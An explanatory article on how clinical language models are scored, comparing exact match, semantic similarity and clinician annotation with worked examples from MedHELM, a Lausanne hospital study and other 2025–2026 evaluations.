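# Evaluating clinical language models with exact match, semantic similarity and expert annotation

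## What is being measured, and the three ways to score it

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it) that people use on medical material. Some are general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, and others have had extra training on medical text. To evaluate a model, people give it a set of tasks and score what it writes. Hospitals may use these scores to choose between products, and researchers use them to rank models, so it matters what the scores measure.

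Clinical tasks vary widely. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents a large suite of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring procedures. It sorts the work into five categories: clinical decision support, writing clinical notes, communicating with patients, medical research, and administration. These categories contain 121 tasks, up from 98 before 29 clinicians reviewed the list. The tasks include generating a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), writing a progress note, routing a patient's message to the right place, and generating a billing code. A billing code is a short string, and an evaluator can usually say which string is right, but a good progress note can be worded in hundreds of ways.

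### Where reference answers come from

Most scoring starts from a reference answer, the text against which the evaluator scores an output. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025), an early account of the MedHELM project, gives an example. The model receives a note about a 70-year-old man with poorly controlled blood pressure, unstable INR results (a measure of how slowly the blood clots) and a past bleed that needed a transfusion. It must give his HAS-BLED score, a tally of risk factors for serious bleeding. The reference answer is "4", with one point each for the blood pressure, the unstable INR, the earlier bleed and his age. GPT-4o answered "4", while Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, answered "3".

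That reference follows from a published rule, and anyone can check it by adding up. Most clinical tasks have no reference that is so easy to verify. The cheapest source is the patient record, such as the diagnosis codes a hospital has already entered. Those codes exist mainly for billing, and *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they vary between institutions and often leave out secondary diagnoses. A model that correctly found hypothyroidism in a note would lose a point if the coder had omitted it.

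Mukherjee and colleagues therefore had a medical student label 180 of the notes and a radiology resident label another 200, both under a senior radiologist's supervision. For each note, they marked each of 29 conditions as present or absent. A list of conditions like this is the core of a codebook, the document that lists the labels and defines what counts as each.

When one reader's opinion is not enough, a panel can supply the reference. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had three doctors draft ten medical scenarios and revise them until all three agreed on the right course of action, on a scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the reference.

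A reference answer is still a human judgment, and readers can disagree about it. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared models with human readers at extracting fields from medical reports. Across five sets of reports, average agreement among the human readers ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. On Dutch melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81, while agreement among the human readers was 0.76. Some apparent model errors may therefore be defensible alternative readings of the report.

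### Why a score is only a stand-in

A hospital wants outputs that are correct, complete, safe and useful, and a score is a proxy for those qualities. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of MedQA, a popular set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They matched each question to ten real cases from a hospital's records that depended on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right and 28% of the real cases. Even on cases that matched a question it had answered correctly, it was right only 29% of the time.

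The comparison is rough because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and a shared diagnosis does not make two cases equally hard. Llama 3's score fell much less, from 54% to 48%, which reversed the two models' ranking. That matters because people use benchmarks largely to rank models.

Bean and colleagues found that people using a model did much worse than the model alone. When GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In a randomised study with 1,298 participants, members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, who could use a search engine or any other method they liked, did better. Users left out symptoms and did not always accept the model's correct suggestions. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better on both tests,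 but it would take a new study to show this, because a high score under one set of conditions is weak evidence of performance under another.

Even on the benchmark's own task, the scoring method can mark a correct output as wrong or a wrong output as correct. This problem is narrower than the other two and comes before them.

### Exact match, semantic similarity and expert annotation

Exact match counts an output as correct only if it equals the reference answer, usually after normalisation, which applies fixed rules to remove harmless differences such as capital letters or date formats. It suits tasks where the model should give a specific expected value. Once the reference exists, scoring each further output takes almost no effort, and the same output always gets the same score. Mukherjee and colleagues compared outputs with fixed yes/no labels, which allowed them to test 46 models on 29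 conditions in 380 notes, about half a million answers. They point out that free-text summaries would have needed careful manual review, which is impractical at that scale.

Exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards for German medical students and asked physicians to judge the answers of five models. On 3,040 of the questions, no model reproduced the reference word for word, so strict exact match would score all of those answers zero, but physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to these questions.

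Semantic similarity is a graded score for how close two texts are in meaning. A program usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together, and then calculates how close the output is to the reference. Older lexical overlap scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count only the words or word sequences that the two texts share. Both kinds of score are suited to measuring how close an output is to the text we hoped for, but embeddings handle paraphrase better. In a study of aged-care records, *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction* accepts "refuse meals" for the reference "reject meals", which exact match would mark as wrong.

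Embedding scores take little compute, but someone has to choose the embedding model and, if the score is to become a verdict, a cut-off. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that these scores can be insensitive to negations, numbers and named entities. This is a more serious problem, because those details are often the whole message of a clinical sentence.

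Expert annotation means that clinicians label or rate the outputs under written instructions, typically with a rubric of criteria and a scale. It suits the question people care about, whether the output is acceptable for its clinical purpose, and it can work without a reference answer. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies with human raters and found that they assessed six qualities: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. The studies defined these qualities differently, and their panels generally had five members or fewer.

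Panels are small largely because annotation takes so much time. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, nine physicians each reviewed 1,000 questions, with five answers per question. At one minute per question, that would take each of them nearly 17 hours. A tenth physician also rated the shared questions, to decide cases where the others had reached no majority. Each new model produces new outputs to read, and *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* describes expanding human annotation at the pace of model development as impractical. Clinicians also disagree with each other. In the German study, pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on 84.1% of answers on average.

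A cheaper substitute is the LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's output. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the work above, estimated that a jury of three such judges would cost at most about $766 to $960 for each model tested. Across 13 healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement between judges and human experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, so a judge needs checking against clinicians on the task at hand before anyone relies on it.

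### Precision, recall and F1

Many clinical tasks ask a model to find things, such as diagnoses in a note or drugs in a letter. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when what the model is looking for is rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition. Evaluators therefore report two other numbers, and often a third that combines them.

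- Precision = correct positives ÷ all positives the model reported
- Recall = correct positives ÷ all positives in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose that 20 notes out of 100 document diabetes, and that a model flags 25 notes, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67. The model gave ten patients a diagnosis that their notes do not support, and it missed diabetes in five others.

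F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, which guards against models that get a high recall by answering yes to everything. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested had a recall of 100% but a precision of 15.1%, giving an F1 of 26.3%. In their table of how often each condition occurred, the overall share of true positives was also 15.1%, so the model did no better than it would have by answering yes to everything.

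F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B and the earlier of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions had almost the same F1 score, at 72.5% and 72.2%. Claude missed a third of the conditions that the human readers had marked and Llama missed about a quarter, but Llama raised more false alarms. That difference could determine which model to choose for a safety screen.

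### One finding, two outputs

The same three numbers can be used to compare texts by counting words instead of diagnoses. Precision is then the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output.

A model might be asked to state the main finding of a chest scan for which the reference answer is "no evidence of pulmonary embolism". A pulmonary embolism (PE) is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually a blood clot. The reference answer has five words, output A has three, and output B has four.

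| Output | Exact match | Words shared | Precision | Recall | Word-overlap F1 | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "no PE seen" | fail | 1 (no) | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.25 | accepts |
| B: "evidence of pulmonary embolism" | fail | 4 (evidence, of, pulmonary, embolism) | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.89 | rejects |

Exact match marks both outputs wrong, although A is correct. Word overlap does worse, because it ranks B above A. Output B drops only the word "no" from the reference, which lowers its score by 0.11. A clinician sees at once that A means the same as the reference in everyday shorthand, and that B reports a clot the scan did not show. A colleague who trusted B might start the patient on blood thinners.

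Normalisation narrows the gap but does not close it. If a rule expands "PE" to "pulmonary embolism", output A becomes "no pulmonary embolism seen" and shares three of its four words with the reference. Its F1 rises to 0.67, still well below B's. Embeddings should raise A's score further. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives a similar example, in which "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" can score high on BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, despite low word overlap. The same review cautions that BERTScore does not test whether a statement is true, so B may still score well even if A's score improves.

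Exact match would have worked for this patient if the task had been to fill a field with "present" or "absent". The choice of scoring method therefore depends largely on the form of the output, and one evaluation may contain several forms. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses exact match for a model's final answers, and text similarity, an LLM judge and human evaluation for its reasoning.

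Exact match tends to mark correct answers as wrong when their wording is unexpected. Semantic similarity can give a wrong answer a high score because it resembles the right one. Clinicians can catch both mistakes, but they disagree on some outputs and have time to read only a fraction of the total. Combining the three methods is useful because they make different errors.

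## Choosing the scoring method from the clinical task

An evaluator can choose a scoring method before seeing any output by asking five questions about the task. Is there one correct answer? Does it have a standard form? If not, are several wordings equally right? Is the reference answer complete? What harm follows if the score misses an error? The evaluator can use the first three questions to identify which methods can work, and the last two to decide how far to trust the score and how much time clinicians should spend checking it.

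### Is there one answer, in one form?

A multiple-choice question has one right letter, so exact match is enough. Evaluators can often turn other tasks into multiple-choice questions. In CLEAR, one of the benchmarks in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, the model must decide from a patient's note whether the patient has a history of suicidal behaviour. It must answer only A for yes, B for no or C for uncertain, with no other text. This makes scoring trivial but removes the explanation and caveats that a clinician would read in real use.

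Some tasks have one correct answer that can appear in several forms. MedCalc-Bench, another part of MedHELM, requires the model to calculate values such as the SOFA score, a whole number that grades organ failure. MedHELM scores discrete answers by exact match but accepts any continuous value within a set range. In EHRSQL, the model writes a database query, for example to count the patients who received a given type of drug twice in the past year. Many different queries return the right count, so MedHELM runs the query and checks the result. This approach is useful for other tasks too, because answers that can be worded freely may still lead to a result with a fixed form.

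The part of a task with a fixed answer may not be the important part. In the Medec benchmark, the model reads a clinical narrative, finds the sentence that contains an error, if there is one, and corrects it. MedHELM scores only whether the model was right about the text containing an error, so a model that notices a wrong antibiotic and replaces it with another wrong one still gets full credit.

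### Are several wordings equally right?

Tasks differ in how much freedom they give over wording and over content. A translator can phrase a letter in many ways, but the translation should contain everything in the original and nothing else, so similarity in meaning to a reference translation is close to what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone who summarises the same letter must also decide what to leave out, and two good summaries may share only half their facts. In decision support, two competent doctors may order different tests. The more freedom a task gives over content, the less an evaluator can conclude from an output's differences from one particular reference.

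### Is the reference complete?

A reference can include facts that the model was never given. In MIMIC-RRS, the model receives the findings of a radiology report and writes the conclusion, and the reference is the conclusion in the original report. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that some of these references included facts from elsewhere in the patient's record. They used GPT-4o mini to flag such references in five benchmarks. It flagged fewer than 5% of references in three of them, and a larger share in MIMIC-RRS and in a set of surgical notes. ROUGE always compares the output with the reference, but MedHELM's jury of language models was instructed to consult it only when needed. This is probably why the jury's average scores were similar for flagged and unflagged cases.

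Other references contain too little. MedHELM's example of a treatment plan for a one-year-old's check-up is a single order for a blood lead test. A plan that also suggested vaccinations would be less similar to the reference, though a paediatrician might well prefer it.

Recall falls when the reference contains facts that were missing from the model's input, because the model cannot extract them. If the reference instead omits facts that were in the input, the model loses precision, because its correct additions count as false positives. A clinician can usually tell which problem is present by reading a few dozen references alongside the model's inputs before scoring starts.

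### What harm does an undetected error do?

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical uses into four levels. At the first, a model gives general information, such as what an MRI is. At the second, it transforms information, for instance by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At the third, it supports decisions, such as whether a patient should have an MRI. At the fourth, it acts as a supervised agent that drafts the order and queues it for sign-off. Ye and colleagues would focus evaluation on factual grounding at the first two levels. For decision support they would add calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and for agents they would add safe use of tools and an auditable record.

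Autonomy is only a rough guide to harm. Extracting a medication list involves little autonomy, but a patient can be injured if the list omits a blood thinner and nobody compares it with the note. So the evaluator should also ask who would see the error before it reached the patient.

Harm also bears on the choice of formula. In MedHELM's example of billing, a patient has chronic lung disease and high blood pressure, and the reference codes are J44.1 and I10. Suppose model A returns only J44.1, and model B returns both codes plus E11.9, for type 2 diabetes, which the note doesn't mention. Model A has an F1 of 0.67 and model B has 0.80. McKinney and colleagues suggest the Tversky index for cases where one kind of error costs more than the other:

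Tversky index = correct ÷ (correct + *a* × extra + *b* × missed)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, this score equals F1. If a missed code matters four times as much as an extra one (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8), A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.91. With the weights reversed, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.71. B would be the better choice for drafting a problem list, because it is easier for a clinician to delete a wrong entry than to notice a missing one. A might be better for billing, where an unsupported code can lead to an overcharge. Since the weights can reverse the ranking, the evaluator should choose them before seeing any results.

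### From task to method

The table applies these questions to eight kinds of task. The primary score is the basis for a decision, and the supporting score is meant to catch problems that the primary score misses.

| Task | Primary score | Supporting score | Expert's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Exact match on the letter | Accuracy by topic | Check the answer key |
| Calculation | Exact match for whole-number scores, a tolerance for continuous values | Average size of the error | Set a clinically acceptable tolerance |
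| Field extraction | Exact match after normalisation, with precision, recall and F1 for each field | Semantic similarity for free-text fields | Write the codebook, label the reference, read the mismatches |
| Coding | F1 over the set of codes | Tversky index, if misses and extras differ in cost | Recode a sample, because recorded codes may be incomplete |
| Translation | Clinicians' ratings of accuracy, completeness and safety on a sample | Embedding similarity between original and translation, to find gross failures | Rate the sample, with at least two raters on some letters |
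| Summary | Fact-by-fact check against the source | ROUGE or embedding similarity, and length | Decide which facts must appear, and judge the omissions |
| Patient message | Clinicians' ratings of accuracy, safety and tone | Readability formula, LLM judge | Decide whether the message is safe to send |
| Decision support | Ratings by several clinicians on a rubric | Exact match on the final diagnosis, if the case has one | Rate every output in the sample for accuracy and possible harm |

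Experts are involved in every row. In the first four, they mostly work on the reference, but in the last four they have to read every model's outputs. Avoiding that reading is the main practical reason to give a task a fixed form wherever its clinical purpose allows.

### Seven tasks in a Swiss hospital

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, had to make these choices for real records. Lausanne University Hospital could not send patient data to outside companies, so the team tested six open models small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. The models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All the records were in French, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so how the team scored them is now more interesting than which one won.

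Three of the seven tasks were extraction. In the simplest, the team took 500 discharge letters and hid two invented sentences in half of them, stating that a dinosaur was called Jackson and that Jackson was purple. The models had to give the dinosaur's colour. Checking the answers for "purple" or "pourpre" was enough to score them, because nothing else in a discharge letter would lead a model to write that word. F1 ranged from 76% for Meditron3-Phi4 to 99.8% for Llama 3.1. Few clinical facts have such a distinctive keyword, so the task tests whether a model can find and connect two sentences but is weak evidence of how well it extracts medical information.

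The second task was to find names, dates, telephone numbers and other identifying details in 3,687 documents, with human annotations as the reference. The overall scores are misleading because they are macro-averages, which give every category the same weight. Four models tied at an overall F1 of 0.33 or 0.34, but Mistral-small scored 0.84 for names and 0.11 for dates, while the other three scored 0.00 for names and between 0.77 and 0.90 for dates. Weighting the published category scores by how often each category occurs breaks the tie, with Falcon3 at about 0.51 and Mistral-small at 0.32. Neither average shows that three of the four models found no names, which a hospital would need to know before using one to remove names from records it plans to share.

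RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, scored 0.94 after training on the hospital's own annotated documents. That figure is consistent with a weighted average, while the other models' scores are consistent with an unweighted one, so the real gap is somewhat narrower than the published one, though still wide. Reading the outputs also showed that Meditron3 had answered "John Doe" every time it had to find a name, which no score could have revealed.

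For the third task, specialists had marked twelve kinds of side effect from immunotherapy, a cancer treatment, in 400 discharge letters. The best model, Phi4, reached a macro-average F1 of only 0.35. It scored 0.67 for pancreatitis but 0.09 for rheumatological effects, so here too the scores for each category matter more than the average.

### The clash over translation

Xu and colleagues evaluated translation with both automatic scores and clinician ratings. The models translated 20 discharge letters from French into English. There was no reference translation, so the team used three multilingual embedding models to measure how close each English text was to its French original. They reported only ranks because the raw values depend on the embedding model. Four clinicians also rated the translations from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied) on accuracy, completeness, readability,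 terminology, safety and structure, and marked any hallucinations (content absent from the original).

| Model | Rank by each embedding model | Clinicians' ratings | Letters with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4 | 1, 1, 1 | neutral | 2 of 20 |
| Falcon3 | 2, 2, 3 | satisfied or better | 1 of 20 |
| Mistral-small | 3, 3, 4 | satisfied or better | 0 of 20 |
| Meditron3 | 5, 4, 2 | neutral | 2 of 20 |
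| Llama 3.1 | 4, 5, 5 | satisfied or better | 1 of 20 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | 6, 6, 6 | dissatisfied | 11 of 20 |

Both methods put Meditron3-Phi4 last. Its failure was easy to detect because the model cut its translations off at about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a letter missing its second half will differ from the original. The two methods disagreed about the five models that completed their translations. All three embedding models ranked Phi4 first, but clinicians rated it only neutral. They were satisfied with Llama 3.1, which ranked fifth on similarity, and found no hallucinations in the output of Mistral-small, which ranked third.

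The team chose three separately trained embedding models to reduce shared biases, but all three may still share the insensitivity of embedding scores to numbers and negations. Their agreement may therefore not be strong confirmation. Ranks also don't show the size of the gaps between scores, so Phi4's lead may have been tiny.

The clinicians' side of the comparison has weaknesses too. Each clinician rated a different set of letters. If one gave lower scores than another, that clinician may have been stricter or may have had harder letters, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The team measured agreement by how widely the four clinicians' average scores for a model were spread. This measure also mixes strictness with difficulty, and it can show perfect agreement among people who never read the same letter. Agreement was lowest on the readability of Phi4, the model at the centre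 of the clash.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the labels "neutral" and "satisfied". The same clinician seems to have rated all six models on any given letter, so a strict rater would have lowered all six models' scores. If all four clinicians had rated even five of the same letters, the ratings would have shown how strict each clinician was.

The hallucination figures are also slightly inconsistent. For Meditron3-Phi4, the paper reports a mean of 0.61 next to a count of 11 out of 20, which is 0.55. A mean of 0.61 would fit 11 out of 18, and other rows also fit 18 or 19 letters, so a few ratings may be missing. The discrepancy is too small to change which model came last. The differences near the top are unreliable for another reason: they rest on one or two letters. A model that hallucinated in 14% of letters would still produce 20 letters with no hallucinations about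 one time in twenty.

Embedding similarity would be a reasonable way to flag truncated or garbled translations here, but these results do not support using it to choose among complete ones.

### Summaries, patient notes and diagnoses

The models also summarised 40 discharge letters in about 300 words each. Clinicians had no time to read the summaries, so Xu and colleagues needed an automatic score. They rejected embedding similarity for three reasons: a summary differs in structure from a long letter, a paraphrase can blur a medical term without the score reflecting it, and the score does not penalise copying or excessive length. They chose the recall form of ROUGE and multiplied it by a penalty for long outputs.

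Meditron3 had the highest plain ROUGE score, 0.287, but its summaries averaged 412 words, and it fell to third place with 0.144 after the length penalty. Llama 3.1, whose summaries averaged 316 words, came first with 0.169.

The team took these low scores as a sign of poor summaries, but this is hard to judge because they don't say which text was the reference. If the reference was the original letter, even a good summary would score low, because a 300-word summary of a 1,500-word letter can repeat at most a fifth of its words. The penalised score can rank the models on overlap, but it can't show whether any of the summaries is good enough to use.

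The team evaluated patient-friendly versions of 14 letters with a French readability formula and ratings from two clinicians, who both read every output. No model's versions scored better on the formula than the original letters, and the clinicians were dissatisfied with the readability and very dissatisfied with the tone. A readability formula measures surface features such as sentence and word length, so it can't assess tone, and McKinney and colleagues point out that a readable passage can still be wrong.

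Decision support was the only task for which the team tried automatic scoring and then abandoned it. The models received the history, examination and test results of ten neurology patients and proposed diagnoses and treatment. They wrote essays, but the reference texts were notes that doctors had written for each other. The layouts differed so much that embedding similarity was unreliable. The notes were also terse and full of the hospital's own abbreviations, so a correct diagnosis might share few words with the reference.

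Three board-certified clinicians independently rated all 60 outputs on seven criteria, or 420 ratings each. No model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. The only statistically significant difference between models was between Mistral-small and Meditron3 on the accuracy of treatment. Ten cases were enough to show that none of these models was ready for use, but too few to rank them.

### How MedHELM assigns its scores

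Rating 60 outputs by hand is feasible, but the MedHELM team had nine models and thousands of cases, and needed rules that they could apply without a clinician at each step. They chose each benchmark's scoring method according to the form of its output. Of the 35 benchmarks in the preprint, 18 use plain exact match. Four use a variant that fits the task: a tolerance for calculations, the result of running the query for EHRSQL, the error flag for Medec, and F1 for billing codes. The jury scores the other 13, which require free text. The published version adds two sets of exam questions, both scored by exact match.

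MedHELM's 35 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories of its taxonomy but not all of its 121 tasks. Fifteen subcategories have only one benchmark. For example, translation for patients is in a subcategory whose only benchmark, MEDIQA, tests answers to patients' questions. A hospital that wants a translation tool will therefore find the task listed in MedHELM but no score for it.

The jury consists of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each rates an output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of the nine ratings. To validate the jury, Bedi and colleagues had 20 clinicians rate 56 outputs on the same criteria, with at least two clinicians rating each output. The outputs were 31 clinical notes that the evaluated models had written from doctor-patient conversations in ACI-Bench and 25 answers to patients' questions from MEDIQA.

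They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the raters or error. They also calculated how well ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the clinicians' ratings.

| Outputs | Jury and clinicians | ROUGE-L and clinicians | BERTScore and clinicians | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
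| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Clinical notes (31) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Patients' questions (25) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The first row is too little evidence for the team's conclusion that the jury agrees with clinicians more than they agree with each other and can stand in for them. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which includes every other figure in the row. On clinical notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with each other, and less than ROUGE-L did. On patients' questions, the jury did better than the clinicians, but BERTScore did slightly better still.

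The comparison also favours the jury. The team compared the jury's scores with the average of the clinicians' ratings, but compared clinicians with each other individually. An average is less noisy than a single opinion, so it is easier to agree with. Before calculating the ICC, the team also rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in severity. That is sensible for ranking models, but it means that a jury's consistent generosity would not lower its ICC, and a hospital that wants to know whether a note is safe would need to know about that generosity.

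A closer analysis in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* shows a more modest advantage for the jury, which did substantially better than the automatic scores in 32–34% of cases and worse in 27–29%. Clinicians have rated outputs from only two of the 13 benchmarks that depend on the jury, so its agreement with clinicians on the other 11 is unknown.

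## Scoring by exact match

Scoring by exact match takes five steps. The evaluator specifies the output format, extracts the answer from the response, normalises the answer and the reference, compares them, and aggregates the results. A poor choice at any step can change the score by tens of points even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Fixing the format and extracting the answer

Evaluators often ask for JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, so that a program can find each answer. The format also needs an explicit value for missing information. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), which covers 185 fields in each of 49 endometriosis ultrasound reports, uses the token NOT_MENTION. A field is correct if the output and the reference both contain the token, and wrong if only one does. This rule penalises invented findings, but it also rewards blanks. If a report mentioned only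 35 of the 185 fields, a model that answered NOT_MENTION throughout would score 81%. The evaluator should therefore also report accuracy on just the fields the reference fills in.

Models don't always follow the required format. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 400 kidney biopsy reports from a London children's hospital. With no guidelines or worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.2 made bracket errors that left its JSON unreadable for 210 reports, and it scored 45.5%. With two worked examples, it produced one unreadable output and scored 83.4%. The examples may also have helped the model understand the task, but the lower score is a poor measure of how well it could read a biopsy report. Evaluators should report the number of unreadable outputs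 and how they affect the score.

If a model answers in free text, a program has to search the response for the answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked 14 open models about breast cancer records. They accepted a response if it contained the right option and none of the wrong ones. Without the second condition, a model could pass by listing every option. They also needed a rule for labels that contain other labels. N1 and N1a both describe cancer in nearby lymph nodes, but N1a is more specific, and a plain search for "N1" would also match "N1a".

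### Normalising both sides

Normalisation should remove differences in form and keep differences in meaning. The same kind of rule can do either, depending on the field.

| Field | Treat as equal | Keep apart |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | "Lasix" and "furosemide" (brand and generic names) | "metoprolol succinate" and "metoprolol tartrate", which act for different lengths of time |
| Dose and unit | "1 g" and "1000 mg" | "50 mg" and "50 mcg" |
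| Date | "4 March 2026" and "2026-03-04" | "03/04/2026" and either reading of it, until the evaluator knows the local order of day and month |
| Abbreviation | "CAD" and "coronary artery disease" | "MS" and any single expansion, because it can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate |
| Diagnostic code | "J44.1" and "J441" | "J44.1" and "J44.9", which become equal if a rule keeps only three characters |

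A synonym list covers only the variants someone has thought of. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses, uses an LLM judge because string matching misses equivalent terms like "CAD" and "coronary artery disease".

Number formats depend on the language of the record. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) worked with trial protocols from Canada and the United States and told their LLM judge to treat "10.000" as 10 and "10,000" as 10000. In a German or Finnish record, where the comma is the decimal mark, the second rule would turn 10 into 10000.

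The evaluator should fix these rules before seeing any model's errors, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka advises. Adding rules to excuse one model's failures will raise that model's score more than its competitors'. Even a justified change can alter the conclusion. Stinard (2026) built a system that retrieves facts from patient records and, in *ClinicalBench*, scored its answers by keywords. An early scorer gave credit to refusals such as "insufficient information in the notes" because their wording matched the keywords. Correcting this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score without the records from about 50% to 21.8%, but lowered its score with the retrieval system only from about 76% to 68.5%.

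The correction was reasonable, since a refusal is not a correct answer, but it raised the system's apparent benefit from about 26 points to 47. In a blinded comparison on 50 questions, the benefit was 22 points when only answers accepted by both of two outside physicians were counted. That comparison used a weaker version of the system, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Stinard also concludes that the keyword scorer exaggerates the gain.

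A simple safeguard is to develop the scoring rules on a separate sample and then freeze them. Saukkoriipi and colleagues reserved 21 question-answer pairs for development and left them out of the evaluation. If a rule has to change later, the evaluator should rescore every model and publish both sets of results.

### A medication field in three parts

Suppose the reference is "metoprolol succinate 50 mg once daily". The table shows how three outputs score as whole strings, ignoring case and spacing, and then by their parts.

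| Output | Whole string | Drug | Dose | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Metoprolol succinate 50mg daily" | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| B: "metoprolol succinate 500 mg once daily" | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| C: "metoprolol succinate 25 mg twice daily" | fail | pass | fail | fail |

Whole-string comparison marks all three wrong, although A is right in every part that matters and B is a tenfold overdose. *Extracting Multifaceted Characteristics of Patients With Chronic Disease Comorbidity* reports the same variation in wording in real outputs, in which a model wrote both "100mg once daily" and "100mg daily" for aspirin.

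When the field is split, averaging the scores for its parts can rank a more dangerous answer higher. B gets two of the three parts right and scores 0.67, while C gets one right and scores 0.33, but B is much more dangerous. The evaluator should therefore also report how many medication entries are right in all three parts.

C gives the correct total of 50 mg a day. That could be enough for a study like *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, which stores each reference as a structured object because its target is the daily dose, but it would not be enough for a medication list that a nurse will follow.

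### When a numeric tolerance is safe

A tolerance is reasonable when the model has to calculate or estimate a continuous value, because rounding at different steps gives slightly different results. If the model only has to copy a number from the record, any difference that remains after unit conversion is an error. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues allowed no margin for counts, so an answer of 14 was wrong if the correct count was 15.

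A percentage tolerance is particularly risky when an evaluator applies it to every numeric field. A margin of 1% would accept 1999 for a diagnosis made in 2015. Tolerances can also hide errors near a treatment threshold. Doctors should not give metformin, a diabetes drug, to patients whose estimated kidney function (eGFR) is below 30. An output of 31 for a true value of 29 is within 10% but on the wrong side of that limit. For such fields, the evaluator can also require the output to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

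### Strict and relaxed span matching

In some tasks, the model must mark entities, which are stretches of text with a label, such as "chest pain" labelled as a symptom. *Extracting Patient History from Clinical Text* (2025) counts an exact match when the label and the boundaries are right. A relaxed match needs the right label but only some overlap in the text. If the text overlaps but the label is wrong, it is a mismatch under either rule.

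Suppose the reference has 10 entities and the model extracts 9. Six match exactly, two overlap with the right label, and one matches nothing.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Relaxed | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.84 |

The difference of 0.21 comes entirely from the two overlapping entities, so someone should read them. If the model wrote "chest pain" for "the chest pain", the meaning is the same. If it wrote "ductal carcinoma" for "ductal carcinoma in situ", it dropped "in situ", which means the cancer has not invaded the surrounding tissue, but relaxed matching still gives it full credit.

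Studies also use the word "relaxed" for different scoring rules. *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes* counts the tokens that the output and the reference share, which gives partial credit within each answer. Its relaxed F1 is not comparable with one from a study that counts overlapping entities.

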